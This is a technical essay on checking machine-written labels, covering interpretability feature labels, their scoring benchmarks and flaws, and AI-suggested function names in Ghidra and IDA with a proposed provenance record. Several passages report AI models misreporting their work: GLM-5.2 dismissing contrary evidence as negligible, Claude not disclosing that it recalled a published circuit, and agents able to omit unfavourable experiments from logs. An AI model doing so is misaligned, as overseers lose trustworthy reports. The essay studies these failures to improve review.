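All these scores concern what activates a feature. To test a claim about what the feature does, researchers change it and look at the network's output. The usual method is steering, which adds the feature's direction to the network's activations at one layer while the network writes:

```
h' = h + α · d
```

Steering changes a model's activations along a feature's direction, by a chosen strength. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, steered Gemma 2 9B with a feature for Portuguese and asked the model to introduce itself in two sentences. Its answer began "I am Gemma" without steering and "Olá! Eu sou o Gemma" with it.

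A steering test needs a comparison with a random direction of the same length, because any large change to the activations can alter the output. A small α may have no effect, and a large one can make the network repeat itself or write nonsense.

A feature may respond to Portuguese without making the network write it, so a failed steering test does not refute a label that describes only inputs. It is therefore useful to score claims about a feature's inputs separately from claims about its effect on output. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that writes both kinds of label, and tests each kind against thresholds fixed in advance. An input label must score at least 0.8 for covering the text that activates the feature and at least 0.8 for excluding text just outside its boundary. The output test has its own threshold.

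In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's published neuron labels. They randomly sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6%, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they used GPT-3.5 to generate 20 words or phrases that fitted it, then put these into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether the label covered them.

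The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, but not to "Thursday". The simulation score had a correlation of -0.1 with the new measure, so it did not show which labels were better. However, all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is harder to find in such a narrow range.

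Their intervention replaced neurons' values on one prompt with their values on another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons carries the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

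Part of the problem may come from the neurons themselves, because a network can spread one piece of information over many of them. The study is also old, and its error rates are weak evidence about the labels that a current model would write for autoencoder features. Newer work has also found that a label can score high without being correct.

### Newer evidence on what high scores mean

Chen showed in October 2026 that good scores on fuzzing tests are possible without reading the label. Neuronpedia stores the passages and answers from fuzzing tests of features in GPT-2 Small. The active passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the highest activation is on the ninth token, because the program cuts each passage around the peak. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Across 500 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language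 models that read the labels reached 0.838.

The stored tests do not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and its lead would not be statistically significant. A rule that only counts the marks does not depend on the inferred version, and it scored 0.969 because inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9.

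A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is not evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better. This doesn't prove that the language models took the shortcut. Each judge had only 16 stored examples in which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the judges rarely made the same mistake. Chen also found no proof that the cue changes the ranking of features, although the test covered only 49 features and one scoring model.

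A simple control is to give the scoring model the wrong label. Chen cut passages from ordinary web text at random points, so that the model could not guess the peak from its position, and ran simulation with real and shuffled labels. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore contain information about the features. Jev had scored 0.478 for the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's own passages, so scores also depend on how the passages are chosen and cut.

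In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues count a share below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. Each cell lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

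| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of active passages | -0.02, -0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Paraphrasing hardly changes simulation and detection scores, as one would hope. But a new random choice of passages changes them so much that the ten best features in one run do not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. The averages stay fairly steady, so the mean alone hides this problem. Fuzzing looks unreliable in every row, perhaps partly because features differ little in their fuzzing scores, which lowers measured reliability even if each score is fairly stable. Either way, a single run is weak evidence about a single label.

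A label that predicts a feature's activations well may still not distinguish it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the different labels that experts had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". A detection score cannot reveal this overlap, because it is computed for one feature at a time.

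The figure of 101 makes the problem look worse than it is, because those features come from two models and 18 layers, and several layers may well each have a feature for plural nouns. McCann also did not count machine-written labels. The problem is more serious within one autoencoder, where someone searching for a label may find several features and choose the wrong one. McCann proposes a test for this but has not run it. The judge would read the label and two passages, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge has no better than a 50% chance of picking the right passage.

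McCann also cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that labels for autoencoder features get similar scores whether the underlying network is trained or has random weights. A feature of a random network can still respond reliably to certain words, so it can be labelled accurately. A high score is therefore no evidence that the network learned the concept in the label.

### Functions with known rules

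Researchers can check a label directly when they already know the right answer. MIT CSAIL built a benchmark called FIND for this purpose in 2023. It supplies functions whose rules the researchers know, which an annotator can test with inputs but cannot look inside. Some functions take numbers, some take text, and some are artificial neurons that respond to one concept, such as ground transportation. An annotator might see a high response to "car" and low responses to "plane" and "boat", and conclude that the neuron responds to road transport but not to air or sea travel.

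MIT CSAIL's agents did better than earlier methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They usually found the general behaviour but missed details, especially where a function was noisy or behaved differently in part of its range. An agent can only notice that different behaviour if it happens to try an input in that part of the range.

The models behind those agents are now several generations old. A more lasting limitation is that FIND's rules, like the artificial neurons used to test MAIA, are probably easier to describe than real features.

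### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers have published explanations of some components of real networks after long study by hand. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether these explanations can serve as an answer key. They used circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one task. Most of the components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the rest are MLPs, which are blocks of neurons.

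| What the network has to do | Network | Components | Groups in the human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choose an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Write the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
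| Give the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Name the object in a particular box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component at a time. It can look up which earlier tokens an attention head attends to and which words the component's output makes more likely. It can also replace the component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measure how the probability of the answer changes. In each round it interprets the previous results, writes several hypotheses and designs new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles, and GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each description to one of the human explanations.

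For comparison, Claude also wrote descriptions in one shot, using a fixed set of results from the same tools. The agent did about as well as one-shot labelling, and both came fairly close to the human explanations without matching them consistently. The matching test is lenient, since GPT-5 only has to choose the closest of two to seven explanations.

Haklay and colleagues then found that the published explanations used to grade the agent were sometimes doubtful. The explanation of the Pythia circuit describes one head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. In the LLaMA circuit, 40 heads are all described as fetching the correct object, but on 500 prompts, one of them attended most strongly to the correct object in only 2% of cases. The description may still be right for the group as a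 whole, but an agent that described this head accurately would lose marks for contradicting it.

The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of experiments. The agent tested whether one head works for companies as well as people, which one-shot labelling cannot do. But if both methods produce the same label, they get the same score, even though the agent has more evidence for its label.

Another problem is that the model may remember a published answer, as it may with function names. When the researchers asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary and John", it listed heads by number and gave their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. It said it did not know the published result for the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but it could guess a similar mechanism.

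To test whether Claude used the evidence, the researchers mixed the tool results with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled part made up more than 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone does not explain the scores. At lower levels, Claude may have recognized the pattern despite the shuffling or relied partly on memory.

The alternative that Haklay and colleagues propose needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the network's output almost unchanged. They exchange two parts separately: the part that determines where a head looks (KQ) and the part that determines what it copies (OV). For each exchange they measure how far the predicted probabilities for the next token move, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS):

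```
distance(head 1, head 2) = ½ · (JS after swapping KQ + JS after swapping OV)
```

A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other in the same group. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from -1 to 1, and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
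| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | -0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 | -0.09 |

The human groups do much better than random ones, which suggests that the distance measures something real. In four of the five circuits, machine-made groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the human groups. Results varied a lot between runs, so the score could help someone choose the best of several. The score tests only the grouping, so it would be the same if an agent put the right heads together but described their job wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

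### Finding the feature for a given concept

SAEScientist-Bench (Tan and colleagues, September 2026) reverses the labelling task by giving an agent a concept, such as Portuguese, job postings or weather forecasts, and having it find the feature that fits best among the 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. This partly addresses McCann's objection, because fitting the description is not enough if another feature fits it better.

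The agent writes its own test passages, up to 64 per request. A tool returns either the features with the highest activations or the activations of features that the agent names. The agent has no internet access and submits one feature at the end. There are 20 tasks, and the benchmark compares each submission with a feature chosen by experts, on three scores:

- Rank is based on how high the feature's activation stands among all features on passages about the concept. Equalling the expert choice gives 100, and the maximum is 200.
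- Activation is AUC rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 100. The inactive passages include near misses, such as English text about the Portuguese language.
- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the output, compared with no steering or a random direction, whichever is higher. GPT-4o rates the outputs.

Ten models each attempted every task three times. These are six of them:

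| Who chose the feature | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The top three differ by no more than the variation between runs. All six models came fairly close to the experts at finding features that separate the concept from other text, but their features had about half as much effect on output as the experts' features, or less. Selecting a feature by its activations is evidently not enough for steering.

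Some of the experts' lead comes from the benchmark's design. The researchers had checked most of the expert features on the evaluation passages before adopting them, which favours those features on Rank and Activation. In the steering test, they looked for a strength for the agents' features that kept the text coherent on five trial prompts, but left the expert features at a strength fixed earlier.

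A good feature can also get a low Rank score. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the passages perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert feature (88.8 against 85.0). But its activations were weaker, so it ranked 643rd on average among all features, while the expert feature ranked 13th. This gave it a Rank score of 4, which lowered its average for the task to 64.

In the search records, agents sometimes used the evidence that should decide a label and sometimes ignored it. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which also activated the feature, and rejected it because it seemed to detect the letters "cat". On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote matching Portuguese, Spanish and English passages, then submitted a feature that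 was more active on the English one. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that was strongly active on a medical history without symptoms, and dismissed that result as negligible in its report.

A feature can also get a high steering score while damaging the text, because the score measures only how much of the concept appears. In the task on property listings, two features chosen by agents scored 90 and 94 for steering, compared with 39 for the expert feature. But GPT-4o judged 32.5% of the outputs from one and 52.5% from the other to be broken or severely repetitive.

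## Marking which labels a machine wrote

If a machine-written name is marked, later readers can tell that it may not have been checked. Without a mark, it looks like a name an analyst has confirmed, and both people and models will rely on it in later work.

### How one wrong name spreads

In this invented program, `sub_401200` expands compressed data:

```
int sub_401200(unsigned char *a1, const unsigned char *a2, int a3)
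{
  int i = 0, n = 0;
  while ( i < a3 )
  {
    int c = a2[i++];
    if ( c < 128 )
      while ( c-- ) a1[n++] = a2[i++];
    else
    {
      int d = a2[i++];
      for ( c -= 128; c > 0; --c, ++n ) a1[n] = a1[n - d];
    }
  }
  return n;
}
```

When a first byte is below 128, the function copies that many bytes from the input. Otherwise, it repeats bytes it has already written. Given the six bytes `03 61 62 63 86 03`, it copies three bytes, "abc", then goes back three places and copies six bytes from there, which makes "abcabcabc". The function has no key, and "abc" is readable in the input.

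An agent could still name it `decrypt_config`. The function turns a block of odd-looking data into a configuration, and malware often encrypts its configuration. The agent saves the name and moves on to the caller:

```
void sub_401300(void)
{
  decrypt_config(byte_406000, byte_405000, 412);
  sub_401700(byte_406000);
}
```

Nothing here contradicts the name, so the agent continues upwards:

| Function | What the agent reads | Name it writes |
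|---|---|---|
| `sub_401200` | The copying loop | `decrypt_config` |
| `sub_401300` | A call to `decrypt_config` | `load_encrypted_config` |
| `sub_401480` | A call to `load_encrypted_config`, then a connection to a server | `start_secure_client` |
| `sub_401600` | A call to `start_secure_client`, repeated after each failure | `secure_client_main` |

The agent's report then describes a client that encrypts its configuration and talks to its server over a secure channel, but the program does neither. Each name after the first was a reasonable inference from the name below it. A reader who sees four names about encryption or security may take them for four pieces of evidence, but they all depend on one guess. An analyst could spend hours looking for the encryption key, or link the program to a malware family that does encrypt its configuration.

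Correcting the first name does not correct the text that was based on it. If someone renames `sub_401200` to `decompress_config`, the new name appears in the pseudocode of `sub_401300`, but `sub_401300` is still called `load_encrypted_config`, and the report still describes encryption.

Ghidra has a tool, BSim, that finds similar functions in other binaries, and a window for comparing two functions side by side. According to Ghidra (2025), version 12.0 added actions to that window for transferring the names of variables and called functions. An analyst can therefore copy a model's guess from an old database into a new one without knowing that a model wrote it. Uploading names from IDA to Lumina can also spread mistakes.

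A wrong feature label can cause further errors in the account of a circuit. Lin's feature labelled "citation numbers" turned out to promote the token 8. Suppose a researcher studying how a network completes "3 + 5 =" finds this feature active just before the answer. Relying on the old label, the researcher might group it with other features about references, name the group "bibliography", and write that the network partly recalls the sum from citations. The next researcher reads only the group's name, which is one step further from the evidence. The label "say 8" would have led to a simpler account, in which the feature makes the right answer more likely.

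### What Ghidra records about a name

Ghidra stores a source with every symbol, which is its term for a name attached to an address. Ghidra's *Enum SourceType* lists four sources, from highest priority to lowest:

1. User-defined, for names that a person enters
2. Imported, for names that come with the file, such as those in debugging information
3. Analysis, for names from Ghidra's automatic analysis
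4. Default, for placeholders made from addresses

The Ghidra 12.0 documentation describes the source as a "prioritized indication" of where a piece of markup came from. An automatic step can check the priority of an existing name before replacing it, which lets Ghidra protect an analyst's work.

A model's mistake gets the same protection if a bridge saves it as user-defined. Suppose an analyst later obtains debugging information for the example program that contains the original name, `lz_expand`. An import step that respects the order would leave `decrypt_config` in place, because user-defined outranks imported. Anyone who checks the name's recorded source would also conclude that a person chose it.

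Saving the name as analysis is safer because imported names and names entered by a person outrank it. But the model's guess then looks like the result of a fixed rule, such as a match with a known library function. A bridge limited to these four values therefore needs a second mark to show that a model wrote the name.

A separate value for AI would be better, and a given copy of Ghidra may have one. The list of four comes from older documentation. Ghidra's comparison of versions 11.4.3 and 12.0 shows no change to the list of sources, nor does Ghidra's comparison of 12.0.4 and 12.1. The 12.1 release notes in Ghidra (2026) don't mention an AI source either. However, a value added in some other release would not appear in any of these. A short script in Ghidra's Python window settles the question for the installed version:

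```
from ghidra.program.model.symbol import SourceType
for s in SourceType.values():
    print(s, s.isHigherPriorityThan(SourceType.ANALYSIS))
```

It prints each source and whether that source outranks automatic analysis. If the list includes AI, the bridge should use it.

In version 12.0, Ghidra's developers made extra source values easier to support by changing various tests that checked whether a source was equal to a particular value. Those tests didn't account for other values, so the developers replaced them with comparisons of priority.

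It is also useful to check which source a bridge writes. The documentation for *GhidraMCP* describes tools that rename functions, add comments and set bookmarks, but none of its five settings concerns the source of a name. The analyst can check by having the agent rename one unimportant function and then hovering over the new label in Ghidra's listing, where the pop-up has shown the source since version 11.4.

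Ghidra also keeps a history of changes to each label, with the name of the user who made them, but a bridge runs inside the analyst's session, so its changes appear under the analyst's name. An agent that works unattended can run under its own account, and that account's name will then appear in the history and on any versions the agent checks in to a shared project.

### What IDA records

IDA's programming interface distinguishes three kinds of name. A dummy name, such as `sub_401200`, is a standard prefix followed by an address. IDA derives an auto-generated name from the content, as when it names a string `aUsage` after its first word. Any other name counts as a user name. A script that sets a name can mark it as auto-generated, but IDA has no category for names from a language model.

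The analyst can test a bridge for IDA with three calls after it has renamed a function:

```
f = ida_bytes.get_flags(0x401200)
print(ida_bytes.has_dummy_name(f),
      ida_bytes.has_auto_name(f),
      ida_bytes.has_user_name(f))
```

If only the last value is `True`, IDA does not distinguish the model's name from the analyst's.

Comments in IDA are plain text with no field for an author. An ordinary comment appears only where someone put it, while a repeatable comment also appears in the disassembly wherever the program refers to that place, so a mistake in it spreads further. For example, a repeatable comment on `sub_401200` that mentions decryption would appear beside every call to that function. A tag such as "[AI]" at the start of the comment would appear there too.

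IDA uses a separate colour for functions that FLIRT has recognised as library code. The colour comes from a property of the function and does not show who wrote the current name. If an agent renames a recognised function, the library colour can remain, and the new name may look as if it came from the signature match. Agents should not rename such functions unless there is a specific reason to doubt the match.

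GhidrAssist avoids part of the problem by keeping the explanations it generates in its own database, outside the Ghidra program, so anyone reading them knows that a model wrote them. But names that the analyst accepts from GhidrAssist go into the program, where they need a mark like other machine-written names.

### What feature databases record

Feature databases usually record more about a label's origin than IDA or Ghidra do. In Neuronpedia's data, a label has separate fields for its text, the labelling method (`typeName`) and the model that wrote it (`explanationModelName`). Each score is a separate entry with its own method and scoring model. One feature can therefore have several labels, like the two on the "dashboard" page, and a new label doesn't have to replace an old one.

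These fields are enough to filter out all labels from an outdated model or to compare two methods on the same features, but not to reproduce a label or its score. A name such as "GPT-4o mini" may refer to different versions of a model over time. The method's name doesn't identify the version of the program that chose and cut the passages, so Chen had to infer it when studying the fuzzing scores.

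Copying a label also separates it from the record of how it was made. A figure in a paper has room for "dashboard" under a node, but rarely for the labelling method, the explaining model and the score. The figure should at least give the feature's number, layer and autoencoder, so a reader can look up the rest.

### Ways to mark an annotation

The simplest mark is a prefix in the name, like the `VIBE_` that Talos used. To keep the prefix out of the name, the mark can go in a comment or in a separate field, such as a tag or bookmark on the function in Ghidra. The most thorough method is to keep machine-written annotations in a separate layer that the analyst can switch off, such as a second copy of the database or a file of names that a script applies and removes.

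They differ most in what happens when the annotation moves or changes:

| Mark | Exported C code | Name copied to another program | A person renames the function | A model reads a caller's pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix in the name | Kept | Kept | Lost if the person types a new name | Visible |
| Tag in a comment | Kept if the export includes comments | Lost | Kept, but may now be wrong | Usually not visible |
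| Function tag or bookmark | Lost | Lost | Kept, but may now be wrong | Visible only if the bridge adds it |
| Ghidra's source type | Lost | Depends on how the copy is made | Changes to user-defined | Not visible |
| Separate layer | No machine-written names while it is off | Not copied while it is off | Depends on the script | No machine-written names while it is off |

A prefix is the only mark that stays with a name wherever it is used and that the next model reliably sees. With a prefix, the agent in the example would have read `ai_decrypt_config` while naming `sub_401300`. That would not have corrected the mistake, and a model may ignore a prefix it has no instructions about. The prompt should explain what the prefix means and tell the model to open the function before relying on its name.

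Prefixes such as `ai_` make names longer and pseudocode harder to read. Ghidra 11.4 added a search-and-replace feature that can rename many parts of a program at once, so someone who finds the prefix distracting can delete it from a thousand names without checking any of them.

Function tags and bookmarks are better for managing the work. An analyst can list every function with the tag `AI_UNREVIEWED`, and since Ghidra 11.4 the tag window can select them all in the listing. *GhidraMCP* has tools for adding, removing and listing bookmarks, but its documentation lists none for function tags, so an agent using it would have to mark its work with bookmarks.

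No mark in the table works well once a person edits the name. If an analyst fixes a typo in `decrypt_confg`, Ghidra records the corrected name as user-defined, although the analyst may never have looked at the code. A comment tag has the opposite problem, because "[AI]" can remain after an analyst has studied the function and chosen a new name. The record should therefore list edits and reviews as separate events.

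A separate layer also lets the analyst test whether one name influenced another. With the layer off, the analyst can ask a model to name `sub_401300` again in a new conversation. The call now reads `sub_401200(byte_406000, byte_405000, 412)`, which contains no hint of encryption. If the new name is `load_config`, the word "encrypted" came from the first name, not from the caller's own code. Switching off the whole layer also removes correct names that the model needs, so it makes sense to hide only the names in question.

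For most projects, a prefix on unchecked names would work well alongside a fuller record in a separate field. Once someone has checked a name, they can remove the prefix and keep the record. In a database where models wrote nearly every name, an "AI" mark hardly distinguishes anything, so marking the checked names is more useful.

### A proposed record

The following record is a proposal. It contains the annotation, an exact reference to the thing annotated, and seven other fields. The entries are invented and continue the two examples above.

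| Field | Function | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | `decompress_config`, at 0x401200 in the file with this SHA-256 hash | "say 8", feature 1187 of this autoencoder, layer 20 of this network |
| Author | Agent, through a Ghidra bridge | Interpretability agent |
| Model version | example-model-2026-11-18 | example-model-2026-11-18 |
| Evidence seen | Pseudocode of 0x401200 and 0x401300, and the 412 bytes at 0x405000. No machine-written names | The 20 passages with the highest activations, and the token after each peak. No earlier labels |
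| Tests run | Emulated on `03 61 62 63 86 03`, returned "abcabcabc" | Steered on 50 prompts, with a random direction as a control |
| Score | None | "8" was the top prediction on 31 prompts, and on 2 with the control |
| Reviewer | None yet | R. Meyer, 1 December 2026 |
| Status | Tested, not reviewed | Accepted for the effect on output only |

A function's label needs the hash of the exact file as well as the address, because an address such as 0x401200 may hold a different function in the next version of the program. Similarly, a feature's label needs the network and autoencoder it came from, because the same feature number may refer to a different feature in another autoencoder.

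The score can be left empty, and the model's stated confidence should not replace it. The test is more informative here. A six-byte input produced a nine-byte output with "abc" repeated, which fits decompression and would be strange for decryption.

An "accepted" status may need to state its limits. The feature's label, for example, was tested only by steering, so a later reader should not use it to predict which inputs activate the feature.

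The program around the model should write most of the record, rather than the model itself. The client or bridge can log which model it called, which functions the model decompiled and what the emulator returned. A model that writes its own record may leave out an unfavourable result, as MAIA could when it chose which experiments to log. The model can add its reasoning in a comment, where readers will recognise it as an explanation and not a log.

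In Ghidra, a script can store the record inside the program without touching the pseudocode:

```
import json
from ghidra.program.model.symbol import SourceType

# once per program:
records = currentProgram.getUsrPropertyManager() \
                        .createStringPropertyMap("provenance")

# for each function:
func.setName("ai_decompress_config", SourceType.ANALYSIS)
func.addTag("AI_UNREVIEWED")
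records.add(func.getEntryPoint(), json.dumps(record))
```

The script uses `ANALYSIS` so that a name chosen by a person, or an imported one, can outrank the model's. If the installed version has a value for AI, the script should use that instead. IDA also lets plugins store their own data in the analysis database, and a plain file next to the database would work for either tool. The file is easier to share and compare, but it can get separated from the program it describes.

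The evidence field is the one that stops a mistake from spreading unnoticed. If it lists the address of every function whose machine-written name the model read, a short program can find everything that depends on a bad name:

```
def dependents(bad, records):
    found, queue = set(), [bad]
    while queue:
        current = queue.pop()
        for r in records:
            if current in r["names_read"] and r["address"] not in found:
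                found.add(r["address"])
                queue.append(r["address"])
    return found
```

When called with 0x401200, it first finds `sub_401300`, whose name relied on `decrypt_config`, then `sub_401480` and `sub_401600`. The analyst can put the prefix back on all three and have a model name them again, starting with the lowest. The list may include names that are still correct, because the model may have read a name without relying on it. In a large program with deep chains of calls, one bad name near the bottom could flag hundreds of functions, and the analyst would have to start with the ones the report mentions.

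The same search works for features if an account of a circuit lists the feature number of each label it used. If someone replaces the label "citation numbers" with "say 8", a search for that feature's number would find the "bibliography" group and the text about it, so that both can be revised.

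## Reviewing machine-written labels and deciding what to accept

Marks show which labels nobody has checked, but a large program can have thousands of unchecked labels. Someone has to decide which to review, how to review them and when to leave something unnamed. The best evidence on how people treat a model's suggestions comes from a study of reverse engineers that Basque and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

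### An experiment with 48 reverse engineers

The participants were 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. Each worked on two stripped programs of 26 functions, a server with its own encrypted protocol and a manager for encrypted files. For both programs, they had to explain how an attacker could read a protected file. They had a language model inside IDA for one program, chosen at random, but not for the other. In total they spent 109 hours and sent the models 1,517 queries.

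The model could summarise or name a function, rename its variables, identify a known algorithm, look for vulnerabilities, explain a library call or answer free-form questions. Participants chose from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

Two researchers scored each written explanation out of 8, with seven points for particular facts and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the points. The study's main measure, the understanding rate, is the score divided by the minutes spent. It favours speed, so a participant who earned 4 points in 40 minutes ranks above one who earned all 8 in 100 minutes.

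With the model, the novices' average rate rose by about 98% and was no longer statistically different from the experts' rate, which did not change significantly. The novices' gain is probably real (p = 0.03), but its size is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for their average rate without the model. One is 0.04 points per minute, compared with 0.07 with the model. The other, from a comparison of novices and experts on the program they did without help, is 0.06, which would make the gain only about 17%.

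### Names people made and names they received

With the model's help, the average number of annotations rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Higher understanding scores were significantly associated with the number of annotations made by hand (p = 0.01), but not with the number the model wrote directly (p = 0.34). The latter number excludes names that people typed after reading the model's answer, so it does not capture all of the model's influence.

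Names that people typed after reading a model's answer may have been the most useful. In 154 cases, a participant asked for a summary of a function and then renamed the function by hand. This sequence correlated with a higher understanding rate (0.40). So did changing a type by hand after a model's summary, and naming a function by hand after a model had named its variables.

An analyst who already understands a function will find it easier to name, so these correlations do not show that renaming a function helps anyone understand it. The same doubt applies to the finding that nine of the ten best performers used the model only on their first visit to a function, because an easy function needs only one visit and the measure rewards fast work anyway. The study randomized only which program each participant had help with, so the novices' gain is an experimental result, while the findings about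 how people used the model are correlational.

The researchers also compared the names themselves with the originals and accepted any name with the same meaning:

| Functions | Correct names from models | Correct names from people |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that implement known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% |

The paper calls the models' lead on known algorithms statistically significant but reports a p-value of 0.4, far above its threshold of 0.05. The figure may be a misprint for 0.04. As printed, it means chance could easily produce a difference this large. For the other functions, the p-value is 0.82, which is no evidence of a difference in either direction.

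The time experts spent on individual functions fits the same pattern. With the model, they were more than twice as fast on four common algorithms, including Base64 decoding, but took at least three times as long on two functions specific to the program.

### When people believe a wrong label

Twenty of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding, ten from people with the model and ten from people without it. Misunderstandings were no more common with the model, but only people who had it described something that did not exist, a buffer overflow that three of them reported. All three had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities. Basque and colleagues add in their conference talk that all three submitted a wrong solution early.

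The talk counts these as three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. The true rate must be higher, because the count includes only hallucinations that someone believed and wrote down. One expert recalled the model reporting a different memory error that did not exist, but did not believe it. A summary from EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, overstates the problem. It attributes false leads in about 20% of sessions to model suggestions, but 20% is roughly the share of explanations with any misunderstanding, and half of those came from people who had no model.

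A wrong name can mislead people even when the code that contradicts it is on the same screen. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) showed four short decompiled functions to 40 people, including 30 students and nine professionals, and asked two questions about each function. For each function, participants saw at random either plain Hex-Rays output or a version with names and types from DIRTY, a small specialised model that Chen and colleagues built in 2021. DIRTY recovers the programmer's own variable name about two times in three.

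The added names and types made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly or how long they took. On one question they did harm. The function visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each. Participants had to say which argument was which:

```
plain:  postorder(_QWORD *a1, __int64 (*a2)(__int64, _QWORD *), __int64 a3)
            v5 = a2(a3, a1);

DIRTY:  postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
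            ret = (e)(cmp, t);
```

The call in the body shows that the second argument is the function and the third is data for it. DIRTY swapped the two, giving the third argument the name and type of a comparison function. Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version answered wrongly. People who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used the arguments, while those who answered wrongly said they had relied on the names and types.

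How much people like a label is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Study participants clearly preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's placeholders, but the names did not improve their answers. Participants who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types higher than those who answered correctly did. Reviewers should therefore have to explain what a function does, rather than say whether its name is helpful, because mistakes in an explanation are easier to notice.

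### Newer models on the same programs

The models have improved a great deal since then. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine newer models the two programs from the earlier study and let them work alone through a tool-protocol bridge to IDA. Each model made five attempts at each program. These are average scores out of 7, without the extra point for a full solution:

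| | Server | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best human performers | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the people. Both programs are small. Their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so remembering it may have helped those models.

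In 2024 an expert reviewer could expect to understand a program better than the model did. When a strong model and a person disagree about programs like these, the person is now about as likely to be wrong as the model, so the reviewer has to test the code to settle it.

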